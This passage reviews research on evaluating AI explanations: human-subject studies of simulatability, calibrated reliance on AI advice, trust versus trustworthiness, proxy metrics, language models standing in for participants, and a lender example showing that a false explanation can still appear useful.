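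In a second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked, and they changed accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this before the study. The method could save researchers a lot of effort, since a pilot without explanations provides the human decisions it needs. However, they did the analysis after they knew the results, and two experiments are too few to show that the method predicts well in general.

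They also applied the measure to sparse autoencoder features used to tell whether a small language model had been trained on toxic comments. The theoretic value of the explanations stopped rising after three features, but the gain in accuracy kept growing, from zero with one feature to 4 points with five. The "human" decisions came from a language model, Qwen3-14B, so this result is weak evidence of how people would use the features.

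The measure works only for cases with known right answers. With images or text, nearly every case is unique, so an ideal decision-maker fitted to past data could memorise the answers. Guo and colleagues group similar cases to prevent this, but the estimated ceiling then depends on how the cases are grouped.

### Can people predict the model?

Earlier experiments mostly measured simulatability, a narrower task. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods with 32 trained undergraduates. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. For forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. For counterfactual simulation, they predicted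 the model's output for an edited version of an input.

The design prevented two shortcuts to a high score. In the forward test, participants predicted the model's output on inputs whose explanations they had not seen, because an explanation can reveal the output, as LIME does by reporting the predicted probability. The researchers also balanced inputs the model got right with inputs it got wrong, so that participants could not score well just by giving the true label.

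LIME raised participants' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Explanations that compared an input with a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 10 points, from 63%. These were the only significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Practice may also have contributed, since everyone first made the predictions without explanations. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them with edited inputs.

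In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues avoided the practice effect by putting each participant in only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their screening. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on seven new images without explanations. The study defined utility as the accuracy of people who had trained with explanations divided by that of people who had trained without them, so a utility above 1 means that the explanations helped. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without using the model.

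| Task | Highest utility of six methods | Control maps |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies, with a model that relied on the background | 1.34 (GradCAM) | 0.95 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 1.13 (plain gradients and SmoothGrad) | 1.02 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 1.00 (plain gradients) | 0.94 |

In the last session on wolves and huskies, people who had trained with GradCAM predicted 84% of the model's outputs correctly, compared with 63% for those who had trained without explanations. No method improved predictions for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that these maps show which part of an image the model uses, but not which features of that part. For example, highlighting a fox's ear does not show whether its size, shape or colour matters.

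### Can people tell good advice from bad?

The apartment-pricing experiments showed that people can predict a model's output well and still miss its errors, so recent trials measure reliance directly. They report how often people accept correct advice separately from how often they override wrong advice, because overall accuracy can hide a failure to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered trial in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Weighted by the system's accuracy, these rates imply that correct decisions rose from about 62%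 to 65%.

That gain does not show that people became better at spotting errors. The system was usually right, so anything that made people follow it more often would have helped, and accepting all its advice would have given 75% accuracy. A better measure of discernment is how much more often people accepted correct advice than wrong advice. The difference was 9.9 percentage points without explanations and 12.3 with them, but this increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

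The researchers also tested showing participants the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the two agreed, participants who saw them overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% without them. But agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed.

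An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the added reliance was on incorrect predictions, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Whether explanations help may depend on the type of task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave students visual puzzles with advice that was right six times out of ten. Error recovery, the rate at which students rejected wrong advice and found the right answer themselves, was 16.2% with explanations written by a language model and 37.5% with a display of the AI's probability for each answer.

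This is limited evidence against explanations, because the difference across the four kinds of support was not significant (p = .055) and each group had only 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers. The advice also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the group given explanations and from a specialised puzzle-solving network in the group given probabilities, so errors may have been easier to spot in one group than in the other.

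The explanations helped most on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Accuracy was 72.5% with explanations from a language model, 55.5% with explanations from experts, 48.5% with the AI's answer alone and 47.0% with probabilities. Error recovery was also highest with the language model's explanations, at 47.5%. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so one set may be a copying error. People who saw the language model's explanations were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Readers can check a written argument against the text of a logic question, which may be harder to do with a visual pattern. However, the studies also used different AI models, which may explain part of the difference.

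Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested models that first detect named concepts, such as "striped chest", and then predict from those concepts alone. Across two studies, 705 people identified sparrows or sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, with a model that was right on 80% of the items.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
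|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Neither kind of concept display was significantly better overall than the prediction alone. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding these people raised the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just significantly better than with the prediction alone (p = .049). People who used the controls may simply have been more careful, although excluding non-users made no difference in the email study.

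*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI support did better than people alone, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that this average may hide a difference between cases where people learned the right answers and cases where they didn't. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (a standardised difference of −0.31). When people also learned the right answer after each case, the estimate was +0.30, though its 95% interval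 ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

This makes sense, because a reviewer who never finds out which flagged predictions were wrong cannot learn how much to rely on the flags. But only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none of them varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is whether people rely on an explanation, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. Questionnaires about confidence or satisfaction measure only trust. In another of Cohen and colleagues' studies, 27 students answered visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed with the answer but rose significantly after the explanation.

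*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that people who trusted the system more, or found its explanations more useful, were more likely to follow its advice whether it was right or wrong. These effects cancelled out, so people with higher trust did not make better decisions. In the sparrow study, people who used the controls were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, but rated the system as less able to outperform a novice. They may have lost some trust because they had seen it misidentify concepts.

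A good explanation should lower trust in a bad model, as LIME did when it showed students that the wolf classifier relied on snow. Developers who treat higher trust as success would count that drop in trust as a failure.

Trustworthiness also depends on who relies on the explanation and for what. In the lender's 100 cases, 75% of the flags mark real errors, so a novice who spots no errors unaided should follow them all. For the experienced reviewer, only three of the seven additional flags (43%) mark errors. The novice should therefore rely on the flags more than the reviewer does, even though their overall accuracy is the same for both. An evaluator who wants to know whether an explanation is trustworthy needs evidence that it is faithful and stable, and that relying on it improves the intended user's decisions.

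### Checking a proxy measure against people's performance

User studies are expensive, so researchers often use proxy measures such as sparsity. To check whether sparsity predicts how well people do, a lender could write notices with two, four and eight reasons, all equally faithful, and assign them to credit officers at random. Some officers should get no explanation and some should get random reasons, since random highlights helped people judge hotel reviews. If the officers who get shorter notices catch more errors, that supports using sparsity as a proxy for this task. The lender should then check whether the pattern holds for new explanation methods and new cases.

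The lender can test stability in the same way, by showing some officers reasons averaged over many runs and other officers reasons from a single run. The two sets of reasons must be equally faithful, or the lender cannot tell whether stability or faithfulness caused any difference in the results.

Colin and colleagues compared several proxies with their measure of utility. Faithfulness, measured by deletion, predicted utility poorly and may even have been negatively related to it. Visual complexity, measured by how well an image file of the explanation compressed, did better on wolves and huskies, where simpler maps helped more, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Explanations were less useful when these regions looked more alike.

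These comparisons cover only six methods per task. With six points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study cannot rule out a moderate link between faithfulness and usefulness. It does show that developers should not assume a better deletion score means a more helpful explanation. SmoothGrad, among the more stable methods in earlier tests, was the only method to help significantly on two of the tasks, but one method is not enough to validate stability as a proxy for usefulness.

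Language models can also stand in for human participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, argue that a stand-in need not match people's scores as long as it ranks explanations in the same order. If μ(i) is people's average score with explanation i and ε(i) is the stand-in's error, the order of two explanations is certain to be preserved when

|ε(i) − ε(j)| < |μ(i) − μ(j)|

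In one study they use, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels and scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with none. The stand-in could therefore rank two of these conditions in the wrong order if its errors on them differed by little more than two percentage points. In another study, healthcare professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a model. Twelve of 14 language models tended to rank these explanations as people had, but the confidence interval lay entirely above zero for only five. Three explanations have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match perfectly one time in six.

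A stand-in may also ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's outputs on inputs where the classifier was right half the time. Given only the task description and class names, with no explanations, one language model predicted over 70% of the outputs on several datasets, so it must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

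When labels such as "Class 1" replaced the class names, so that the stand-in would have to use the explanations, the highest scores came from a fake explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a fake as a control and using more inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a related correction that accounts for whether someone could predict the output from the explanation alone.

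### When a false explanation helps

An explanation can improve decisions and still be false. Suppose the lender tells every refused applicant, "We refused you only because of your high utilisation." This is false, because the loan model refuses only applicants who have both a short history and high utilisation. But lowering utilisation alone would reverse any refusal. Kenny and colleagues score recommendations by whether people follow them, multiplied by the benefit if they do. The notice could score very well on this measure, because its advice is simple and always works.

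But no refusal was due to high utilisation alone, and an applicant whose file wrongly recorded a short credit history would have no reason to check it. The evaluator could add error-finding to the task, and the notice would then score badly. This works for uses the evaluator can foresee, but explanations often reach people who use them for something else. An auditor who read the notices, for example, would conclude that the model ignores payment history.

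*ALMANACS* (2023) offers a partial safeguard by testing explanations on inputs that differ from the examples people learned from. A false explanation that happens to work on familiar cases is then more likely to fail. The utilisation notice would still pass a test that checked only whether its advice works, because the advice works for every applicant the model refuses.

Guo and colleagues point out that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve understanding. That is a good reason to judge a flag that only means "check this prediction" by the errors it helps people catch. But a statement of why the model refused someone also makes a claim about the model, which people may rely on for purposes the lender never tested. The lender should therefore require such statements to pass a suitable test of faithfulness, then use people's performance to choose among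 those that pass. The true statement "Lowering your utilisation would have been enough for approval" gives the applicant the same useful advice as the false notice.
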